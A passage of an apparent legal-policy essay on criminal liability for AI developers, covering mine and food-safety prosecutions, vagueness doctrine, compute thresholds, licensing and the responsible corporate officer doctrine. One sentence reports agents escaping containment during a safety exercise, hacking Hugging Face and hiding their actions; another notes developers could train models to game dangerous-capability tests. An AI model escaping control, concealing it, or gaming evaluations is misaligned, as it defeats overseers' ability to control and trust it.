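Prosecutors instead charged Blankenship with conspiring to wilfully break mine safety standards and obstruct the regulator, and with misleading investors about safety. Inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times in the two years before the explosion, for problems such as poor ventilation and build-ups of coal dust. Jurors saw evidence that Blankenship had received regular reports of the violations while pressing managers to produce coal. They also heard recordings he had made of his own phone calls.

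In December 2015 the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards but acquitted him of the more serious charges. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and he served the prison term.

One year was the maximum because US mining law treats a first wilful violation of a safety standard as a misdemeanour. Several less senior people at Massey received longer sentences for felonies:

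- The president of another Massey subsidiary received 42 months for conspiring to violate standards and to impede inspectors.
- Upper Big Branch's head of security received 36 months for lying to investigators and trying to have records destroyed.
- A superintendent at the mine received 21 months for conspiring to impede inspectors.

The four sentences are hard to defend as a ranking of blame. The man with the most power received the shortest one, because the law punished interfering with inspectors far more heavily than deciding to run an unsafe mine. Bills to make wilful safety violations a felony were introduced after the disaster, but they failed. An AI law would produce the same result if it made lying to the regulator a felony but skipping the tests only a misdemeanour.

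Blankenship argued on appeal that the trial judge had defined "willfully" too broadly. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2017), the appeals court disagreed and held that reckless disregard of whether the company was breaking safety standards counted as willful. This reading made it easier to convict an executive who had not personally ordered any particular violation. An AI law that uses "willfully" without defining it would leave judges to decide whether recklessness is enough.

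The citations were also important evidence. Inspectors had used each one to notify the company of a specific breach, and after hundreds of them the chief executive could not easily claim ignorance. Milder enforcement is usually an alternative to prosecution, but here it helped make prosecution possible. If AI executives faced prison under a law that provided no inspectors to issue citations, prosecutors would have to find out what the executives knew from emails and colleagues' testimony.

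### What an AI licensing law could copy

Nuclear power and mining have institutions that most AI regulation lacks. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, because a rare accident in either could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and collects the objections to this comparison. The objections are that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz argues the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

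A legislature could create licences fairly easily. A licence identifies who is responsible and lists the conditions they accepted, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rules. A regulator could make a particular safety test a condition of one company's licence without asking the legislature to amend a statute. It could also suspend the licence, a threat that would matter to a frontier developer even if no prosecutor filed a charge. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill would do much of this.

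Kierans and colleagues instead suggest a voluntary scheme in which a federal body certifies developers' safety practices. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents, as a model for encouraging companies to join. This would probably meet less political resistance than compulsory licensing, but a developer could decline the certificate, and prosecutors would then have no condition to enforce.

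**Resident inspectors** are also feasible at AI developers. The NRC stations its own staff at nuclear plants, and Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the basic inspection programme at thousands of hours for each of the country's 95 commercial reactors. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government could afford to place inspectors at all of them, though it might struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the developers. The inspectors would need access to training records and unreleased models. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

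Inspectors don't guarantee safety. Davis-Besse had inspectors, yet no more than half an inch of steel prevented a serious accident there. At Upper Big Branch, guards at the gate radioed ahead when inspectors arrived, which gave people underground time to fix or hide problems. Kierans and colleagues also cite research which found that in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, formal compliance existed alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Courts later acquitted three former executives of the plant's operator over the disaster. An AI regulator would need the right to look at logs without warning, and a separate penalty for anyone who tipped off the staff or altered the records.

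A legislature can only partly control whether an industry has a **small number of sites**. Reactors are large and immobile, and their fuel is hard to obtain. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that few companies own or rent enough of them, and a licensing law could cover those companies. But anyone can cheaply retrain a published model, so licensing would work much better for the original training run than for what people do with the model afterwards. American law requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, which suggests that an industry can have many sites and still be inspected regularly, as long as inspectors can find them.

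**Detailed technical rules** would be the hardest to supply. A nuclear inspector can compare a leak rate with the limit in the plant's licence, and a mine inspector can check methane in the air against a legal limit. Those limits are based on decades of engineering and, in mining, on what was learned from many deaths. Researchers have no measure as settled for how dangerous an AI model is, and a test that is informative this year may be useless for next year's models. A regulator could still require a developer to run a named test, keep the results and report them truthfully, and could replace the test when it became outdated. Prosecutors could then charge an engineer who knowingly skipped the test, but passing it would not show that a model was safe.

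## Whether the forbidden act can be defined clearly enough

In the United States, a criminal law that is too vague is unconstitutional, and a court can dismiss a charge under it even if the accused did something dangerous. This is a serious problem for AI laws because legislators mostly want to prohibit dangerous capabilities, which researchers can't yet measure reliably. They can measure how much computing power a company used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

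### What fair notice requires

The Supreme Court gave the classic explanation of why laws must be clear in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him under an ordinance against noise that disturbs classes. The Court said that vague laws punish people who could not have known what was forbidden, let police, judges and juries decide for themselves what the rule is, and deter people from lawful speech. Grayned still lost this part of his case, because anyone could judge whether a noise was disrupting a school. A law can therefore use imprecise words if people can apply them to something they can observe.

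Courts sometimes uphold a vague law by interpreting it narrowly. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the collapsed energy company Enron, faced a charge based on a statute against depriving others of "the intangible right of honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the US Supreme Court limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks, which most earlier cases had involved. Prosecutors had not accused Skilling of either, so the statute did not cover his conduct. A court could not easily narrow a new AI offence in the same way, because it would have no earlier cases to show what the offence mainly covered.

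In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law listed some of those felonies, such as burglary and arson, then added any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was too much. The Court had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases before ruling it too vague. It added that a phrase like "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when a jury applies it to what the accused actually did.

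In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences are less severe. It is also more lenient towards rules for businesses, which can study the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. A court might expect a frontier developer, which has plenty of lawyers, to cope with some uncertainty, but the threat of prison for its staff would push the court towards the stricter test for criminal laws.

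A duty to do "adequate testing" could work as a civil rule even if it were too vague to be a crime. A regulator could decide which tests it considered adequate and order a developer to run them. A legislature could then make it a crime to disobey the order, which would be much clearer than the original duty.

### What a guilty mind can fix

Requiring knowledge or wilfulness can save an imprecise law, because it protects people who break the law by honest mistake. Suppose a statute made it a crime to release a frontier model "without adequate safety testing". Our engineer runs three tests out of five that other developers commonly use, then releases the model. The outcome would depend on the mental state in the statute:

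- **None.** The engineer finds out at trial whether three tests were enough. A court would quite likely strike the law down.
- **Knowledge that the testing was inadequate.** The engineer is innocent if they honestly thought three tests were enough. An email saying "this isn't nearly enough, but we launch on Monday" could convict them.
- **Wilfulness.** Prosecutors must also show that the engineer knew the release was illegal. Their best evidence would be a letter from the regulator, sent before the release, saying that the company had to run all five.

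The Supreme Court took a similar approach to doctors in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). Doctors may prescribe opioids only for a "legitimate medical purpose", which is an imprecise phrase. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescription was unauthorised.

Requiring proof of intent protects defendants from vague laws, but it also makes convictions harder to obtain. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a Georgia sheriff had beaten a handcuffed Black prisoner to death, and federal prosecutors charged him with wilfully depriving the man of his constitutional rights. The Supreme Court upheld the vague statute by requiring proof that the sheriff had specifically intended to take away a right that the law had already made definite. The jury at his retrial acquitted the sheriff.

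Requiring a guilty mind can't fix a vague law if there is no settled fact for the accused to know. Nobody can know that a model outperforms people in "most domains" if nobody has agreed what the domains are or how to count them. Requiring knowledge also does little to stop prosecutors from applying the same words differently.

Recklessness, the standard in the Sanders-Casar bill, may even worsen the problems caused by a vague definition. If a developer's lawyers warn that the definition might cover its next model, their warning becomes evidence that the company knew about the risk. Prosecutors would have less evidence against a less careful company that never asked. An offence of recklessly breaking the law therefore needs a clearer definition than one of wilfully breaking it.

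### Would GPT-6 Astra be superintelligent?

Under an early definition, which Sanders and Casar later narrowed, a system was superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually refers to a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can.

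Suppose the original definition had been law that day, and prosecutors charged Brockman. They would show the jury his remark, and his lawyers would answer that AGI was his word and not the statute's. Both sides would then argue about nearly every phrase:

| Words in the definition | Prosecution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed" | Equalling people is enough | Equalling people on a written test is different from equalling them at the job |
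| "human" | An ordinary adult | A specialist in the relevant field |
| "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Writing, programming, mathematics and translation are already a broad range | A broad range must include the things at which Astra is worse than people |
| "can easily be modified" | Anyone with access could connect it to better tools | Nobody had made that modification |

The prosecution has the better reading of "match or exceed" and probably of "broad range". But many models older than Astra would also be illegal if the standard is an ordinary adult, and Astra itself might be legal if the standard is a specialist. Prosecutors could choose whichever reading suited them, which is what the Court warned about in *Grayned*. A judge would probably either strike the definition down or resolve the doubt in Brockman's favour.

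The bill as introduced has a narrower test, which requires a system to exceed people across most domains. The case against Astra would be much weaker under that test, but jurors would still need a list of human cognitive domains and a way to tell whether Astra outperformed people in more than half of them.

The word "superintelligence" has no settled meaning in Washington either. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 defines it differently. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, its definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A court would still apply the statute's definition, but the change would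 do little to help ordinary readers understand a ban on superintelligence.

**Precursor characteristics** are a more serious threat to existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a precursor characteristic as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A system that displayed any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally.

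Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that leading developers' models already meet this definition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could debate whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" settles the matter. The sponsors said in September that models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

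Reason's conclusion is plausible but stated too confidently. Automating "the process" of research could mean automating all of it, and a court that applied the rule of lenity might well choose that reading. Casar is most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but the original bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. He has since proposed a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which would need a definition that separates automating a research programme from helping a programmer write code.

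The phrase "could lead to" resembles the clause the Court struck down in *Johnson*. If a judge treated the six characteristics as examples, the jury would have to imagine how some other characteristic might contribute to a technology that does not exist yet. Limiting the offence to those six characteristics would remove that problem, though "greatly accelerate" would still need a numerical threshold.

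### What the developer knew before training

Before training Astra, OpenAI would have known roughly how much computing power and what data it planned to use, and how well smaller models had performed. Developers can often predict from smaller models how fast a larger model's average error will fall, but they are much worse at predicting which skills it will have.

A company may violate a ban on developing a system with certain capabilities before it can run the test that shows the system has them. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to rely on the company's internal forecasts, which would encourage staff to stop writing forecasts down.

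The ban on possession could also discourage developers from testing their models after training. A developer that found a precursor characteristic in its new model would know that it possessed an illegal system, so an executive who feared prison might prefer not to run the test. The sponsors' summary would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to expect companies to find them. The bill would also need to protect a company that reported the discovery and shut the model down within, say, 48 hours.

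A law against deliberately trying to build superintelligence would largely avoid the timing problem, because prosecutors could prove what the company intended. But it would mostly catch companies that announced their goal, since others could train the same model and describe it as a better assistant.

### Three clearer triggers

A legislature could instead make the offence depend on the amount of computing used in training, a failed test or a missing licence. The table compares these with a definition based on human performance:

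| Trigger | Can the developer tell before training? | How precise is it? | How quickly does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance | No | Low | Slowly in principle, but its meaning changes with opinion |
| Training computation | Yes, approximately | High | Within a few years |
| Failing a named test | No, but it can tell before release | High, if the law fixes the procedure | Possibly within a year |
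| Operating without a licence | Yes, if the law says who needs one | Very high | Slowly, because the regulator can update the conditions |

**A compute threshold** gives developers the best warning of what is forbidden. The Sanders-Casar bill would set it at 10²⁵ operations and S. 2938 at 10²⁶. Lawyers could still argue over whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate training data, but legislators could settle those questions in one paragraph of the statute.

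Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which weakens a fixed threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with about an eighth of the computation in two years, and the threshold would not cover the new model. The threshold can also cover a large but harmless model, such as one trained only to forecast the weather.

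The two bills update their thresholds differently. The Standard reports that the head of the Sanders-Casar department would adjust the threshold every year. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress Docket notes that Congress would have to approve it. This gives elected legislators the final say on who is covered, but it is slower than an annual adjustment by the department head. Congress can take years to agree on AI legislation, so the threshold in S. 2938 might never change in practice.

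**A failed test** is much closer to what legislators care about. They could make it a crime to release a model that had scored above a certain level on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The engineer would have a dated result and a clear instruction not to release the model. But the score can depend on how long the model works, which tools it has, and how hard the testers try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The law would have to specify all of this, and developers could then train their models to get a harmless-looking score.

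**Operating without a licence** is easy to prove, as nuclear law shows, but the law still has to define who needs one. Requiring a licence for "anyone training a dangerous model" would make the offence vague again. A compute threshold would work reasonably well, because a developer wrongly covered by it would have to apply for permission rather than abandon the model. An unsure developer could also ask the regulator before starting.

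Some critics of the Sanders-Casar ban would accept this sort of regulator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, recommended an AI agency to the Senate in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he writes that the United States "certainly" needs one and may need a temporary pause, but that the bill as first announced goes too far.

The most workable combination would require a licence for training runs above a set amount of computation and specify tests in the licence conditions. Prosecutors could then charge people who knowingly trained without a licence or broke a condition. The main gap would be dangerous models trained with too little computation to need a licence.

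### Can an agency write the crime?

If tests go out of date within a year, Congress can't realistically write each new one into a statute. American law lets an agency fill in the details of a crime if Congress creates the offence, sets the punishment and gives the agency enough guidance.

The Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for breaking an agency's rules in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). Pierre Grimaud had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's rules required. The Court held that the secretary was only filling in details, since Congress itself had made breaking the rules a crime.

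*Touby v. United States* (1991) is a better comparison for AI. Chemists were evading drug laws by slightly altering banned substances, so Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug temporarily when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Toubys had manufactured a stimulant called Euphoria after it had been temporarily banned under this law. The Court upheld the law unanimously because Congress had listed what the Attorney General must consider before banning a drug. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give clearer guidance for crimes than for civil rules. An AI regulator could use a similar power to ban a newly discovered dangerous capability for a year while it wrote a permanent rule.

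Some justices want tighter limits on how much power Congress can delegate. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Congress had let the Attorney General decide how registration duties applied to sex offenders convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the law 5–3, but Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress had handed over the power to write a criminal code. In 2025 a six-justice majority kept the existing, fairly lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a civil case about telecommunications charges. An AI statute that let an agency make whatever rules are needed for safety would risk being struck down, while one that listed specific harms and the evidence required would probably survive.

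A new rule also can't make past conduct criminal. If a regulator lowered the compute threshold in June, prosecutors could not charge someone for a training run that ended in May. They might be able to charge someone who kept running the model in July, so the regulator would need to give existing models a grace period.

Current federal policy disfavours creating crimes of this sort. On 9 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which discourages criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offences. Under the order, prosecutors should focus on people who know what is forbidden and choose to do it anyway. Agencies must list their regulations that carry criminal penalties, along with the mental state each requires. When an agency proposes a new rule that could lead to prosecution, it should say so in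 the official notice.

These requirements are sensible for any AI regulator, whatever one thinks of the president's wider opposition to AI rules. An engineer could look up which tests carried criminal penalties and what prosecutors would have to prove. But the order exempts laws on national security and defence, which might include rules about AI and weapons. It also cannot override a statute, and a later president could revoke it.

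### Breaking a company's own promise

Many developers say in published safety policies which tests they will run and when they will stop. When the sponsors announced their bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted voluntary pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and presented the bill as a way to make the companies keep those pledges.

Breaking a voluntary promise is not normally a crime. If our engineer skips a test that the company promised on its website, a prosecutor would need something more:

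- **Fraud.** The company made the promise to get investors' or customers' money and never intended to keep it. Changing its mind later is not enough.
- **A false statement.** An employee knowingly told a federal agency that the company had followed the policy.
- **A legal duty to comply.** A statute makes it a crime to break the policy. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but only under threat of civil penalties.

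The third option is attractive because the company wrote the rule and can hardly complain that it was unclear. But it would also encourage companies to write weak rules. Staff at a developer that promised five tests could be prosecuted for skipping one, while staff at a competitor that promised "appropriate evaluations" would be safe. Lawyers would soon remove the numbers and deadlines from the policies. California's civil regime already lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

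A legislature could reduce this incentive by requiring certain tests in every policy and barring companies from weakening their policies without the regulator's approval. This would in effect be a licensing system. If the legislature didn't want one, it would be better to treat broken promises as civil violations and prosecute only lies about them.

### Is a model speech?

Developers could also argue that restricting AI violates the constitutional right to free speech. They would point to disputes over encryption software in the 1990s, when exporting it required a government license. In *Bernstein* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source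 code.

A licence to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might look similar. Researchers publish weights so others can study and build on their work, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication.

The best reply is that governments can regulate what code does even if the code is also speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it online. Weights are also less like ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way. The free-speech argument is weaker still for a private training run, because the company publishes nothing.

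The free-speech objection is strongest when a law targets what a model says. Tennessee's proposed felony for training a chatbot to provide emotional support would be much more vulnerable to it than a compute threshold. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. If other courts decide that it is protected, they will also require any criminal law that restricts it to be more precise.

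### Who decides whom to prosecute?

An administration could use a broad AI law to punish its enemies and protect its friends. The Blaze's *Bern notice*, an opinion column in a conservative outlet, warns that officials in the proposed department could favour politically connected companies or promote ideological causes. If Reason is right that leading models already have a forbidden characteristic, the danger is greater, because prosecutors could charge almost any frontier developer and choose which ones to spare.

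The courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. A defendant must show that prosecutors had a discriminatory motive and did not charge similar people. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants in Los Angeles suspected that prosecutors were singling out Black people for crack cocaine charges. The Supreme Court refused to make the government hand over its records, because the defendants had not shown that it had declined to charge similar people of other races.

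The Blaze proposes leaving more of the regulation to the states so that no single official controls the whole industry. It acknowledges that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow. State prosecutors can be political too, and a frontier developer operating nationwide could have to answer to the most hostile one.

A narrow offence would better address the worry about selective prosecution. If the crime is training above a published threshold without a licence, a charged executive could point to a competitor that did the same and escaped prosecution. That comparison is much harder to make when the crime is building something that "could lead to" superintelligence. Congress could also require the regulator to publish its findings before referring a case to prosecutors, and let companies challenge licensing decisions in court.

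None of this would stop a president from ignoring a political ally's violation. But most federal crimes have a five-year time limit for prosecution, so the next administration could still bring the case. It could also prosecute an executive who relied in good faith on the previous administration's reading of the law, unless Congress makes the regulator's written approval a defence.

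## Officers held liable for the position they hold

Even a clearly defined offence leaves open who is liable when a company commits it. A chief executive who did not take part in the crime, encourage it or know about it is normally innocent. American food and drug law makes an exception called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets courts convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation, even if the officer knew nothing about it. An AI law with the same rule could make a chief executive guilty when an engineer skipped a required test.

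### A drug seller and a supermarket president

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he had known about the adulterated drug.

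An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought the law applied only to the company. The Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if only companies paid penalties, these would become a licence fee for illegal trade. The law placed the risk of a bad drug on those who could find out about the danger, since customers could not. But the Court refused to define which employees stood in a "responsible relation" to the danger, calling any attempt "too treacherous", and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

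The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found mouse droppings in the meat room and a rodent-chewed hole in a bale of lime Jello.

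The FDA sent another letter in January 1972. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating. Inspectors returned in March and found that the warehouse was cleaner but that rodents were still getting at the food.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to three. It said that officers must look for violations and correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. The 1970 letter hurt Park's defence badly. Because mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, the letter gave him good reason to know that his system wasn't working.

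### What prosecutors must prove

Under *Park*, the prosecution has to show that:

1. the company broke the law, for example by storing food where rodents could contaminate it;
2. the accused's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it;
3. the accused failed to do so.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused knew about the violation, but a job title alone is not enough to convict. The judge at Park's trial told jurors that they did not have to find him guilty just because he was president.

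An officer can also argue that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation. The officer must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it. The Court said the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible". It added in a footnote that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses free of obvious filth.

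AI executives might find this impossibility defence less useful than it looks. Suppose a law made it an offence to release a model that can break into computer systems. An executive could truthfully say that nobody knows how to train a highly capable model that lacks this ability. Prosecutors would answer that the company did not have to release the model.

The defence would be stronger for an accident during testing. According to Axios, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they were doing. If letting agents escape were a crime, an executive could plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen the first escape. After that, the executive, like Park after the 1970 letter, would have to show that the company had changed its system.

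### Three months in prison for contaminated eggs

Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, but Jack DeCoster and his son Peter did. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. FDA inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Salmonella was about 39 times as common in the company's eggs as in eggs nationally.

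The DeCosters both pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that it had found no one at the company who knew, during the months covered by the charges, that the eggs were contaminated. But tests of the hens and barns had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, and the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010, though the law did not yet require more. The DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, so they knew what might work in Iowa. Employees had also bribed an inspector and falsified safety records. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

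The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, with three different opinions:

- **Judge Murphy** held that the DeCosters were answering for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. She found that they had been negligent.
- **Judge Gruender** agreed, but only because of the negligence. He read *Park* as requiring it, and thought that imprisoning officers purely for a subordinate's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns.
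- **Judge Beam** dissented. He thought that sending the two men to prison without proof of a guilty mind violated the constitutional right to due process.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *DeCoster* in 2017, leaving unsettled whether an officer who took reasonable care could go to prison. Both judges in the majority relied on negligence, so the case is a weak precedent for imprisoning a careful executive.

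### The same idea in pollution law

Congress wrote the doctrine into the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, which for criminal cases define a "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". Their main offences still require negligence or knowledge. Under the Clean Water Act, a first negligent violation carries up to one year in prison and a knowing one up to three. Knowingly putting somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury carries up to 15 years.

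When an offence requires knowledge, an officer's position alone cannot prove it. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil* (1991), an appeals court overturned the conviction, under a different statute, of a waste company's president whose firm had taken hazardous waste to a site that lacked the right permit. The trial judge had allowed jurors to treat his responsibility for the business, and his awareness of earlier illegal shipments, as proof that he knew about this one. The doctrine therefore makes it easy to convict senior people of minor offences, but it helps prosecutors much less with serious ones.

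### Consent, connivance or neglect

British workplace safety law reaches senior people by a different route. Section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes a director, manager or similar officer guilty of the company's offence if they consented to it or connived at it, or if it was attributable to their neglect. The maximum sentence is generally two years in prison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the terms in *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*:

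- **Consent** means that the officer knew the facts that made up the offence and agreed to run the business that way. It is no defence that the officer didn't know it was illegal.
- **Connivance** also requires knowledge. In practice, it covers an officer who knew what was going on and let it continue.
- **Neglect** means that the officer failed in a duty of their own. The officer may have been unaware of the facts but ought to have known them.

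Prosecutors must prove that the company committed an offence, but they don't have to prosecute the company as well. This would be useful if an AI developer had gone bankrupt before the trial.

Neglect is much like the negligence that Judge Gruender thought American law requires. In 2007 the Court of Appeal confirmed that neglect can cover officers who did not know the facts. Local Government Lawyer's *In the line of fire* suggests that this little-noticed ruling may have mattered as much as the Corporate Manslaughter Act passed the same year. According to HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*, directors cannot avoid liability by arranging the business so that they never hear bad news.

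British courts look at a person's authority rather than their title. In *R v Boal*, the Court of Appeal set aside a bookshop manager's convictions for fire safety offences because he was responsible only for the shop's day-to-day running. The judge said that this type of offence was for people who decide company policy and was "not meant to strike at underlings". In *Armour v Skeen*, a court upheld the conviction of a Scottish regional council's director of roads. He was not a company director, but he had failed to write a safety policy when the council told him to.

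### Is it fair to convict someone who didn't know?

Supporters of the American doctrine argue that it stops executives from benefiting from ignorance. If prosecutors must prove what a chief executive knew, the executive is safest asking few questions and putting nothing in writing. Under *Park*, an executive who doesn't ask faces as much legal risk as one who does, and has less chance of preventing the violation. Requiring proof of guilty knowledge might also make such laws impossible to enforce, according to a 1943 ruling that the Eighth Circuit cited. That case also involved a company president sentenced to three months over bad eggs.

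Critics object that guilt should be personal. Justice Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, argued that the company might fairly hold its president responsible for mismanagement, but that this did not make him a criminal. He also argued that only Congress could create such a crime and that it had not clearly done so.

Justice Stewart's dissent in *Park* is harder to answer. He accepted that officers could be guilty of negligence, but said the judge never told the jury to look for it. In effect, the judge told jurors to convict Park if they found him responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. Such an instruction would be dangerous in a trial after an AI disaster, when jurors might want someone to blame and the chief executive would be the most famous candidate.

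Requiring negligence would meet most of these objections. Executives would still have a reason to ask questions, because a reasonable executive would ask them, and careful executives would not be convicted. In 1948 the Senate voted to go further for food and drugs by limiting the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators dropped the change from the final bill. The main difficulty for AI is that the industry has no settled standard of reasonable care. Prosecutors could prove negligence fairly easily if an executive had ignored a written warning from the regulator, but much less easily if the company had followed a common practice that turned out to be inadequate.

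### Why the sentences are short, and what that means for a 20-year bill

Most of the offences to which the doctrine applies without requiring a guilty mind are misdemeanours with a maximum of one year in prison, partly for constitutional reasons. The DeCoster court said that a crime in this category need not require a guilty mind if the penalty is "relatively small", a conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended the result. It had already decided in 1975 that one year was small enough. Another appeals court ruled in 1985 that a two-year maximum for a felony was too long.

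The Supreme Court has also treated long prison sentences as a reason to require proof of a guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle modified to fire automatically, and its owner said he did not know it could. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew the rifle could fire automatically.

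A bill that threatened AI executives with 20 years in prison just for their position would therefore almost certainly fail, or a court would interpret it as requiring a guilty mind. The Sanders-Casar bill requires recklessness, which makes its long sentence much easier to defend, but executives would again benefit from not knowing about risks.

A better design would have two levels. An officer who negligently failed to prevent an illegal training run could face up to a year in prison, while one who knew it was illegal, or recklessly ignored the risk, could face a much longer sentence. Food law works somewhat like this. When the Court decided *Park*, a first offence carried up to one year, or up to three if committed with intent to defraud or mislead. A second conviction also carried up to three years, even without that intent, and an AI law would do better to leave that rule out.

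### Who could have stopped the training run?

Suppose an AI law required a regulator's approval before any very large training run. The head of research orders a run before the approval arrives, and an engineer starts it. The head of research is the obvious defendant, since giving the order is taking part in the offence. It is less clear who else should be liable. HSE's *Prosecuting individuals* suggests sensible questions, such as whether the person had effective control over the matter, whether they had received warnings, and whether they failed to take obvious steps.

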